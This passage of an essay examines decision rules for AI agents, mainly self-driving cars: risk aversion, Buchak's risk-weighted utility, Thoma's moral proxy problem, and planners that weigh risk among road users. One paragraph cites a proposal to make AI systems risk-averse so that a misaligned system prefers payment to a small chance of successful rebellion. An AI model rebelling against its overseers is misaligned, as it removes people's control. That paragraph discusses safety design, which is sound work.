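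Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the coherence of models' preferences by making outcomes better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 series of seven statements, each running from the least to the most desirable version of an outcome, and compared every statement with 30 others. A model passed a comparison between a series and another statement if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 per cent with reasoning and 41.3 per cent without. Both models date from early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.

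The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere in a series counts as a failure, and most series did rise overall. But badly written statements do not fully explain the failures, since the models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a fitted statistical model predicted most of the choices left out of the fitting, even for models that often failed the strict test. They conclude that it is easy to fit a utility function to a set of choices, and that a good fit does not show that the agent will choose consistently in new cases. If a designer took such a function from a language model and put it in a car, the car would follow those utilities far more consistently than the language model does.

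## How much caution the decision rule should show

A designer who has settled her probabilities and utilities still needs a decision rule. The usual rule, maximising expected utility, ranks options only by their average utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets whose payoffs are in units of utility. In the first, the bettor gains 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. In the second, the bettor gains 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. In the third, the bettor has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining about 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. Each bet averages 4.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, though hardly any person would be.

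### Flattening utilities and caution about spread

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) describes someone who takes a guaranteed £100 over a 50 per cent chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Perhaps the first £100 matters more to her than the next £200. If £100 has a utility of 10 and £300 a utility of 17, the gamble has an expected utility of 8.5, so she maximises expected utility by taking the guaranteed money. Economists say that money has diminishing marginal utility for her, because each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

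Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources this way, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. This is meant to make a system with bad goals prefer a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. The proposal changes the system's utilities but not its decision rule.

But the person with the £100 might value every pound equally and still dislike the chance of ending up with nothing. Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion. Her main example is a computerised rescue centre with one team and two accidents. If the team goes to the first accident, it will certainly save one person. If it goes to the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody, so the expected number of lives saved is 1.5. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the sure rescue even after reflection,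 and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They could do so while valuing every life equally.

A designer could imitate this caution with a flatter utility function. If saving three people has a utility of only 1.8, the gamble is worth 0.9, which is less than the sure rescue's 1. But if the centre adds up utilities across accidents, it will also prefer saving one person in each of two accidents, for a total of 2, to saving three people in one accident. It will do so even when every rescue is certain to succeed, whereas someone who is only cautious about risk would save the three.

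Thoma notes that many economists define utility as whatever numbers represent an agent's preferences. On that definition, the 1.8 does not measure how much a life matters, and expected utility theory can accommodate pure risk aversion. Engineers, however, usually write an objective that measures how well the machine has done and then maximise its average, which rules out pure risk aversion.

Some kind of caution is common. Clatterbuck and colleagues report experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk averse, depending on the version. In one version no prize was above $3.85. A flattening utility function is a poor explanation for caution at those stakes, since few people's lives change much between $2 and $4.

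### The case for maximising expected utility

The main argument for the rule rests on the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, and a coin toss will decide whether it gets to choose between them or gets some fixed prize. If the agent gets the prize, its preference makes no difference, and if it gets to choose, it still prefers X. So the agent seems to have no reason to let the fixed prize affect its preference, whatever that prize is.

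In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which most people do let it. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the usual numbers, which we can set out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

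Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them millionaires for certain, and prefer D to C, because their chances are poor either way and D has the bigger prize. But on tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. On the other 89 tickets the choice between A and B makes no difference, and neither does the choice between C and D. In terms of utilities, preferring A to B requires

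0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0)

and preferring D to C requires the reverse. No utility function for money satisfies both, however much it flattens.

Someone who defends the axiom can say that people are making a mistake here, as they do in long division. She can also distinguish outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in bet D, because of the regret, and if so the two preferences are consistent. This defense can apply even to a car's choices, since the people it acts for may feel regret although the car does not. But if outcomes can be split without limit, the axiom no longer rules out any preferences, which was also the problem with transitivity.

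Another argument is that a trader could take money from anyone with these preferences. Suppose she holds bet B and pays a dollar to exchange it for bet A. The trader then tells her whether her ticket is above 11. If it is, she gets the million that B would have paid her anyway. If it is not, she has a certain million, but she may now prefer B's ten chances in eleven of $5 million and pay another dollar to switch back. Whatever her ticket, she is a dollar or two poorer than if she had kept B. If she would keep the million instead of switching back, the trader can take money from her in the same way with C and D.

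She can escape by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, or by settling on bet A in advance and sticking to it. A car could stick to a plan better than most people, since its designer can build the plan into its software. But someone has to decide whether the plan should cover one manoeuvre, one journey or everything the car will ever do.

Engineers are most likely to be convinced by an argument about the long run. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would decline a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would be more willing to accept a hundred such tosses. Each toss pays $125 on average, and the chance of losing money over a hundred tosses is only about 7 per cent. An agent that faces enough independent gambles of similar size will almost certainly do best by always choosing the option with the higher average payoff.

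This doesn't help someone who will make the choice only once. It also assumes that the agent can afford to keep playing, and a person with only $750 has an even chance of losing it all on the first toss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies AI agents that must stop acting when their resources run out. It points out that the person an agent acts for may not face the same limit, so the agent's incentives can differ from that person's aims.

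### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She keeps the probabilities and utilities and adds a function r, which represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. To score a gamble, the agent lists its possible utilities from the lowest, u₁, upwards. It counts u₁ in full, since it will get at least that much, and then adds each improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

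REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because an improvement with a 50 per cent chance gets a weight of only 25 per cent.

In the rescue example, the gamble's lowest result is 0 and it has a 0.5 chance of improving on that by 3, so it scores 0.5² × 3 = 0.75. The sure rescue scores higher, at 1. Squaring the probability is equivalent to trying the gamble twice independently and keeping the worse result. Both tries succeed a quarter of the time, so the expected result is a quarter of three lives, or 0.75.

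The same function fits the Allais choices. If the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, bet A scores 1 and bet B scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while bet C scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and bet D scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. The agent prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do. Buchak can allow this because she replaces the independence axiom with a weaker one.

It also makes the car wait behind the cyclist instead of squeezing past. When an injury is very unlikely, squaring the chance of avoiding it almost exactly doubles the weight of the injury. The cost of the close pass then rises from $0.40 to $0.80, and that of the wide pass from $0.50 to $1.00. The cost of waiting rises only from $0.55 to $0.70, because its $0.15 of injury doubles but its certain $0.40 of delay does not.

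A designer could have produced the same driving by keeping the old rule and pricing an injury at $2 million. An observer could not tell a cautious car from one that puts a higher price on injuries where all the dangers are rare, as they are on an ordinary road. *Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) gives a car a "risk aversion factor" that determines whether it runs a red light, and sets the factor using an industrial safety standard's table of acceptable risks. The factor is a penalty for having an accident, so in the terms used here it belongs with the utilities.

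This limits how useful Buchak's rule is for cars. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian stumbling beside the road, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer expected deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two. But with r(p) = p², both figures roughly double and the car still changes lanes. To make it stay, the designer would need a function that rises very steeply as p approaches 1.

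Critics of Buchak's rule also object that it can make an agent turn down free information. Suppose a road to a third site has a 50 per cent chance of being open. If it is open, the rescue team will save three people there whatever the centre decides. If it is blocked, the centre must choose between the original two accidents. Before anyone checks the road, a plan to take the gamble if it is blocked has a 75 per cent chance of saving three and scores 0.75² × 3 = 1.69. A plan to take the sure rescue scores only 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5. But if the centre learns that the road is blocked, the sure rescue scores 1 and the gamble 0.75, so it abandons the plan that scored higher. According to the rule, the centre would therefore do better to decide without checking. An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to avoid a free report that only tells it about the world. Buchak's rule is hard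 to recommend for a car because the car might ignore its own camera.

A defender of Buchak can reply that the centre could check the road and still follow its original plan. That again raises the question of how much one plan should cover. Thoma turns this into a question about whom the machine is deciding for.

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma starts from the premise that today's machines cannot bear moral responsibility, so they act as "moral proxies" for people. The moral proxy problem is deciding which people a machine should act for. A self-driving car might be a proxy for its owner, for the human driver it replaces, or for the designer or regulator who decides how a whole fleet will behave.

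A human rescue coordinator will rarely face the choice between the two accidents more than once, and may reasonably want to be sure of saving somebody. But someone designing software for many rescue centres might have to settle a hundred such choices at once, each independent of the others. If the centres always take the sure rescue, they save 100 people. If they always gamble, they save 150 on average, and they save fewer than 100 only if they succeed 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04 per cent. Thoma argues that always taking the sure rescue would be unreasonable in this case.

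The designer can reach this verdict even if she is as cautious as the coordinator. If she applies r(p) = p² to the total number of lives saved, a hundred gambles score about 141 and a hundred sure rescues score 100. She would switch to the gambles as soon as she had three choices to settle, when the gambles score 3.09 and the sure rescues score 3.

But her near-certainty depends on how large the gamble's advantage is. Thoma points out that an agent that cares only about averages would gamble even on a 34 per cent chance of saving three, which saves 1.02 people on average. A hundred of those gambles would have about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the safe option would save, and she would need nearly 50,000 gambles to bring the chance of doing worse than the safe option below 0.1 per cent. If her software will meet only a few hundred such cases, the long-run argument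 doesn't settle whether it should gamble.

Cars pass cyclists so often that a cautious designer's choice can depend on whether the formula is applied to one manoeuvre or to the whole fleet. A hundred million close passes would cause 40 serious injuries on average, while the same number of waits would cause 15 and take up about three million hours of passengers' time. At the designer's original prices, the passes cost $40 million and the waits $55 million. Applying r(p) = p² raises these totals only to about $44 million and $57 million, because the number of injuries varies little from its average over so many manoeuvres. The designer will therefore have the fleet squeeze past, although the same formula, with the same probabilities, utilities and degree of caution, makes the car wait when it is applied to one manoeuvre.

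Thoma allows that people who face a risky choice very often may have reason to follow the averages too. That reason would not apply to the owner of one car. Even if the car made a thousand close passes a year for fifty years, it would cause only 0.02 injuries on average, so she would still face a large chance of no injuries and a small chance of a disaster. Only someone who decides for millions of passes can expect the risk to average out.

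Looking at the whole fleet may also make a designer more careful. At $1 million an injury, squeezing past saves one car forty cents, but across the fleet it saves three million hours and seriously injures 25 more people. Seeing those totals, she might decide that she had set the price of an injury too low. That would change her utilities, and she could again prefer that the car wait, even though she had no aversion to risk as such.

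The calculation also assumes that the injuries are independent, as Thoma does in her examples. But cars that run the same software share its faults, so a fleet averages out bad luck on particular roads but not those shared faults. Suppose that, because of a software flaw, the risk of a close pass is equally likely to be 0.5 or 7.5 in ten million. The average is still 4, but the fleet will now injure either about 5 people or about 75. With r(p) = p², the close passes cost about $59 million and the waits still cost about $57 million, so the cautious designer makes every car wait.

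### Whether rationality can choose the viewpoint

An agent that maximises expected utility avoids the moral proxy problem in one sense. If total utility is the sum of the utilities of the individual cases, the policy with the best average total also has the best average in each case, so the same policy is best from both the owner's viewpoint and the designer's. Thoma argues that engineers who adopt this rule have tacitly sided with the designer, because indifference to the spread of outcomes is generally plausible only from the designer's viewpoint. She does not treat the agreement between the two viewpoints as a further argument for the rule, though an engineer might.

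The axioms of rational choice do not settle which side to take. They constrain how an agent's preferences among its acts fit together, but leave open whether the act is "pass this cyclist" or "install this policy in every car". In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute seminar on an earlier version of the argument, Thoma noted that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but does not determine which attitude they should change. In the fleet case, the cautious owner and the bolder designer are not even inconsistent, because they are different people making different choices.

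A car's designer chooses for the whole fleet, but that doesn't settle whether she should average results over all the cars. A solicitor with a thousand clients could also average her results over all of them, yet each client still expects advice that suits his own case. Whether the designer is more like that solicitor or more like a public health official is a question about her role, which we can't answer from the axioms or the accident records.

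Thoma gives reasons for and against letting owners decide how cautious their machines are. Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, so respect for reasonable pluralism favours letting owners choose, perhaps with an adjustable setting. Owners are also closer to the harm, because they decide to use the car, may be in it when it hits someone, and have to live with the memory. On the other hand, a fleet of cautious machines will almost certainly save fewer people, and its designer would have to ignore consequences she could plainly foresee. Whose car ever meets an emergency is also largely a matter of luck, so it seems unfair to hold the unlucky owner responsible.

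Thoma does not choose between the two sides. Regulators must accept worse results overall if the car acts for its owner. A car that acts for the designer will sometimes do things that careful people in its place would reject, and firms or governments will gain control over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. The designer cannot make the car a proxy for both, because she has to fix the scope of the choice before analysing it. In a shorter article, Thoma adds that the right answer isn't obvious and may vary by context.

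### Choosing for people whose caution is unknown

If the car acts for its owner, the designer still has to decide how cautious to make it. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma asks whether someone who chooses for another person may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must adopt that person's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the question to AI systems. An assistant that writes emails in a user's name represents her and should be about as bold or cautious as she is. A system she uses as a tool only needs to get good results, so its developers could offer a small menu of settings, as pension funds do.

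They add that a car should not copy a reckless owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the limit. Copying a cautious owner can be just as bad, because a car that learns its passenger is very averse to being late might speed to get her there on time. An instruction to be cautious is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which outcomes to be cautious about, and how to weigh a late passenger against an injured cyclist is again a question of utilities.

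When nobody knows how cautious a person is, Buchak recommends choosing as if she had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need permission to arrive late because she stopped to fix the belts, even if they would all have preferred to go without. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them a chance of something better. Treating losses as much more important is already strongly risk averse, so the principle presupposes some of the caution it recommends.

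Some writers have also applied the default beyond cars. They infer that we should be risk-avoidant in decisions that mainly affect future people, and that this makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because humanity's survival carries large risks of its own. Mogensen raises objections to that inference in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) closely linked the problem of taking risks for one other person to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens among many. If she is right, a designer who decides how cautious the car should be must also decide what is owed to the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver.

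## How risk is shared among the people affected

The expected cost of an act does not depend on who bears the risk. In the cyclist example, all the risk of a close pass falls on the cyclist, but the expected cost would still be $0.40 if she, the passenger and the oncoming driver each faced a third of it. Someone may accept every number in the table and still object that the car puts all the danger on one person. A designer who wants to act on that objection needs a way to judge how an act spreads risk.

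### Four ways to judge a spread of risk

Writers on self-driving cars mostly use four principles. A designer can minimize the total risk, the differences between people's risks, or the harm to whoever fares worst, or she can cap the risk to any one person. The table applies these principles to the three acts, measuring the worst harm by the highest individual risk.

| Injuries per ten million manoeuvres | Wait | Close pass | Wide pass |
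|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Differences between people, added up | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Highest individual risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Within a cap of 2 per person? | Yes | No | Yes |

Waiting does at least as well as either pass on every row, but it costs the passenger $0.40 of time. If that is too expensive, the principles favor different passes. The close pass has the smaller total risk, while the wide pass has smaller differences in risk between people and a lower maximum risk.

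A cap of 2, like the cap of 3 considered earlier, rules out the close pass and leaves the wide pass as the act with the lowest expected loss. The cap protects the cyclist, but it makes the car choose the act that injures the most people, 5 per ten million instead of 4. A cap of 1 would leave only waiting. A lower cap would rule out all three acts, so the designer would need a further rule.

She could instead keep the sum and multiply the cyclist's risk by a weight k. The close pass then costs $0.40 × k, the wide pass $0.40 + $0.10 × k, and waiting $0.50 + $0.05 × k. The close pass is cheapest when k is below 4/3, the wide pass when k is between 4/3 and 2, and waiting when k is above 2. The risk figures already reflect how easily cyclists are hurt, so she needs another reason for the weight, such as that cyclists endanger other people much less than drivers do, or that this cyclist gains nothing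 from the time the car saves.

Utilitarians favour the smallest total risk, at least if the same injury reduces everyone's well-being equally. Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, favour small differences in risk between people. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off. Contractualists in Scanlon's tradition also look at individuals, because they compare people's objections one at a time rather than adding them up. A cap on each person's risk suits theories of rights, under which a person may refuse a serious risk however much others would gain.

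Egalitarians and followers of Rawls disagree about the wide pass. It puts all three people in more danger than waiting does, but the differences between their risks are no larger. If only differences mattered, the two acts would be equally good. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, since an egalitarian has to say that things improve in one respect when the better-off lose something and nobody gains. Followers of Rawls avoid the problem by giving priority to the worst-off. They prefer waiting because the highest risk is 1 if the car waits and 2 if it makes a wide pass.

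### Fair chances and fair results

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case in which people may care how a decision is made as well as how it turns out. In one version, a doctor has a single dose of medicine and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. She can give it to Ann or toss a coin. If curing either patient has a utility of 1, giving the dose to Ann has an expected utility of 1, and so does the toss (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1). The independence axiom requires the doctor to be indifferent between the two options. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance, and he used the case to object to a theorem by Harsanyi that derives a utilitarian sum from the axioms of rational choice.

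Tossing a coin for the dose gives Ann and Ben equal chances, but only one of them is cured. Now suppose the doctor could split the dose, with a 50 per cent chance that both halves work and a 50 per cent chance that neither does. Each patient's chance would be the same as with the toss, and the expected number of cures would still be 1, but both patients would get the same result. Someone who cares only about fair chances is indifferent between tossing and splitting. Someone who cares about fair results prefers splitting, and someone who counts only cures is indifferent among tossing, splitting and giving the dose to one patient outright.

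The complaint against the close pass is mainly about who bears the chance of injury. Almost every close pass leaves all three people unhurt, and the rest leave one injured. Waiting usually ends in one of the same two ways. A designer who looked only at how many people were hurt would not notice that the injured person in a close pass is always the cyclist. The chances might even out over a lifetime if everybody cycled as much as they rode in self-driving cars, but many cyclists will never ride in one.

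Expected utility theory can accommodate Diamond's preference if it treats "Ann is cured after a fair toss" and "Ann is cured because the doctor picked her" as different outcomes. The designer has to decide that this difference matters, as with any other distinction between outcomes. She also has to ensure that the agent keeps a record of the toss. Suppose a self-driving car must pass close to one of two cyclists and picks which one at random. If it makes a new plan several times a second and has no record of the toss, it will have the same reason to toss again, and may veer from side to side until it is too late to miss either cyclist.

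### A planner that combines the principles

Geisslinger and colleagues use all four principles in their planner. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk R that each path poses to every road user. R is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm H, which is the estimated probability of a serious injury if the collision happens. R is therefore comparable to the risks in the cyclist example.

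Harm depends on how abruptly a collision changes a road user's speed, and the change is larger for the lighter party. For a road user A hit by B, it is

Δv of A = [mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)] × relative speed

If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle and is travelling at 20 in the same direction, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 kilometres an hour and the car's by less than 2. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to estimate how this change in speed relates to serious injury, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

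The planner uses a path that breaks the cap only if it has no better kind of path available. Among acceptable paths, it chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and mobility. If no path is acceptable, it ignores comfort and mobility and minimises the cost of risk alone. That cost has four terms, where n is the number of road users:

- Bayes: J_B = Σ R_i / n, the average risk.
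- Equality: J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j| / [n(n − 1)/2], the average difference between two road users.
- Maximin: J_M = (max H_i)^γ, the worst harm to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- Responsibility: J_R = Σ r_i × R_i, where r_i is at least 0 and below 1, and is higher for people who are more responsible for the danger.

The designer chooses the weights w in the total:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

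The maximin term includes harm but not probability. It treats a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8 as worse than a one-in-ten chance of one with a harm of 0.7. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term to Rawls, but Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions and the life prospects of its worst-off members, not with the worst crash that might follow from one manoeuvre. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objection as saying that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other.

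Leaving out probability also makes the maximin term much larger than the others. If the average risk is one in a million, the Bayes term is 0.000001, while a worst harm of 0.5 gives a maximin term of 0.5 when γ is 1. With equal weights, a small change in the worst harm would outweigh any likely change in the average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues include γ to compensate for the missing probabilities. A γ of 20 shrinks 0.5 to about one in a million, but it also makes a harm of 0.6 count about 38 times as much as a harm of 0.5. The choice of γ therefore matters as much as the choice of weights.

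The equality term brings back the levelling-down objection. Suppose a car with one passenger meets a cyclist on an otherwise empty road, and the cyclist's risk is 4 in ten million whatever the car does. The passenger's risk is zero on one path and 1 in ten million on another. The second path raises the average risk from 2 to 2.5 in ten million but lowers the difference between the two people's risks from 4 to 3 in ten million. If the two terms have equal weights and nothing else differs, the planner will choose the second path, which endangers the passenger and helps nobody.

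The responsibility term reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to create them. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility to people who break traffic rules, drive a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision, as a driver who runs into someone from behind usually did. They think this is fair, and that it may also deter pedestrians from stepping into the road, counting on the car to stop. They admit that a car cannot judge responsibility well. For example, it may not be able to tell whether a pedestrian ran into the road through carelessness or because someone was chasing him.

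The 2022 preprint divides the Bayes term by the number of road users, n, but not the responsibility term. If a cyclist with an r of 0.5 is one of three road users, the Bayes term adds a third of her risk to the cost and the responsibility term subtracts half of it. On these two terms, endangering her would lower the cost, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent. Dividing the responsibility term by n as well would correct this.

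Discounting risks to motorists also has different effects from giving more weight to cyclists. In the cyclist example, the car makes the wide pass if the designer discounts the risks to the passenger and the oncoming driver by more than a quarter. No larger discount will make it wait, because the danger to motorists counts for less while the delay still counts in full. The car will wait if the designer instead gives the cyclist's risk a weight above 2.

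### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and the researchers' scenario library also included dangerous situations written by hand. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the car. For comparison, they ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

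Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most risks were close to zero. The ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar under both. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the higher risks, because a collision hurts them more. The crashes in the simulations broadly fitted this pattern, but the harm to people outside the car was similar under the two planners. The researchers attribute this similarity to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

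*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train a car by reinforcement learning. The program, EthicAR, learns to collect rewards for speed, progress and arrival while keeping the total ethical cost below a limit. It was trained on 1,300 scenarios recorded in American cities and tested on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 on the planner's scale, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a standard program without the ethical cost. The car's own risk was also lowest with EthicAR, at 0.029, compared with 0.041 for the selfish version and 0.082 for the standard program.

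Li and Okhrin's results only partly support their conclusion that protecting others also protects the car. With the loosest limit, the selfish version had a lower risk to itself than the ethical one, 0.025 against 0.031. In a simpler program trained with the strictest limit, the ethical version put other people at more risk than the selfish one, 0.213 against 0.158. The spread between scenarios was often as large as the averages, so how well a program learned may have mattered more than its objective.

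In one of their test scenarios, which resembles the cyclist example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard program and two simpler versions tried to overtake, while EthicAR stayed behind. But EthicAR's rewards contain value judgements too. EthicAR loses 15 points for hitting a cyclist or pedestrian or for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

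Tolksdorf and colleagues object that earlier planners estimate risk only from the car's perspective. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, while that driver doesn't know where the car will go next. The researchers therefore calculated one risk from the car's perspective, using its uncertainty about the other road users, and another from each other road user's perspective, using that person's uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" car minimised risk from its own perspective, an "altruistic" car minimised it from everyone else's, and a "collective" car minimised the average of the two.

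In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective car reduced the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with the egoistic car, and raised its own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic car did worst overall because it took on so much risk. When merging into traffic, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a wider one if they could not.

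The researchers had to assign the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, because good models of it do not yet exist. They also decided to count a person's uncertainty about the car as part of her risk. A cyclist who doesn't know that a car is behind her may swerve into it, so her uncertainty puts her in real danger. But if the car would avoid her anyway, her uncertainty is closer to fright, which a designer may think deserves less weight than injury.

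All three studies compare cars that account for everyone's risk with cars that account only for their own. They suggest that a car can often protect other people while leaving its passenger only slightly worse off, which is desirable under most ethical theories. But a plain utilitarian sum also includes everyone's risk, so these comparisons do not show whether the equality and maximin terms improve on it.

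### What people choose when they place the car

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example, without claiming that they are correct, and planned to ask the public about the weights. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), takes the weights from an experiment on participants' preferences among the principles.

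*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a separate experiment in which a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany chose where to place a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could move the car left or right in 99 steps. The researchers told them that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the car was more likely to hit the closer road user. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision.

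When one car carried more people than the other, participants put the self-driving car closer to the one with fewer people, accepting a higher chance of a collision than in the middle to make the worse collision less likely. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves. This surprised Krügel and Uhl, because in earlier studies of unavoidable crashes people had approved of cars that save the most lives but wanted their own car to protect them above all else. Misunderstanding does not explain the result, since 99 of 108 people in a follow-up study knew that the middle was safest. But nobody in the experiment was in danger, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating it with money at stake.

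A cyclist got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Because every collision was fatal, the extra room could not reflect the cyclist's greater vulnerability. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the smaller risk cyclists impose on others could justify giving them extra room.

Two details in Krügel and Uhl's (2022) preprint complicate the use of such answers. Participants moved the car less when the fuller vehicle was on the right, perhaps because German drivers learn to leave a corridor for ambulances beside the far left lane. A driving habit may have affected what looks like a moral preference. They also report that 4,104 people took part but only those who answered both control questions correctly could finish, so the answers come from the 44 per cent who understood the task. People who misunderstood it will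 also share the road with the cars.

Survey answers also depend on the options offered. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) discusses the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which 2.3 million people chose which of two groups a car should kill. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked similar questions and found that 96.1 per cent of participants preferred to save children over elderly people. When they added an option to treat both groups equally, only 22.2 per cent still chose the children. When they reworded that option so that it also mentioned killing, the share choosing the children rose to 38.8 per cent.

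The Moral Machine's researchers replied that participants who could adjust their results afterwards mostly kept their strong preferences. Paulo and colleagues suspect these participants may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They also point out that "equally" could mean ignoring people's ages or choosing at random, as in Diamond's case. Choosing at random would kill the larger group about half the time, and hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted to save fewer people.

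Krügel and Uhl nevertheless see a moral case for training cars on public judgements. On contract theories of risk, people may impose a risk only if those affected have agreed to it, and a program trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as a kind of collective agreement. People also give their answers before they know whether they will be the driver or the cyclist in a particular encounter. A car can follow those answers, whereas a human driver in a hurry may forget her principles.

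This is a good reason to consult the public, but an average of people's answers does not show that everyone affected agrees. If most people place the car close to the cyclist, a cyclist who objects has not consented, and a contractualist in Scanlon's tradition would still ask whether her objection is reasonable. Evans and colleagues describe a similar tension. Intended users may not accept a car that ignores common moral attitudes, but a car that learns only from those attitudes may also learn people's prejudices. Surveys can show which settings people will tolerate and whether a designer has mistaken her own taste for common sense, but not whether the majority treats the minority fairly.

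### Whether weights settle the conflict

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, and cite the European Commission's expert group in support. A car that minimised only total risk might put one person at very high risk, while one that minimised only differences in risk might endanger everybody equally. Their co-author Franziska Poszler told European Scientist that designs based on traditional ethical theories had reached a dead end, because in many traffic situations the car could not avoid violating some principle. She said that working with probabilities allows finer judgements. Geisslinger and colleagues add that perfect solutions will probably never exist, but that this should not stop engineers from building ethics into cars.

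This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect planner, and explicit weights are easier to criticise than hidden ones. But the conflict between the principles reappears in the choice of weights. Suppose a lorry is approaching fast from behind, so the car in the cyclist example can't wait and must choose the pass with the lower weighted total. Under the Bayes and equality terms alone, the total is 4/3 × w_B + 8/3 × w_E for the close pass and 5/3 × w_B + 2/3 × w_E for the wide pass. The wide pass has the lower total when w_E is more than a sixth of w_B. A utilitarian who thinks equality has no value of its own will set w_E to zero and choose the close pass, and she will find no reason in the formula to change her mind.

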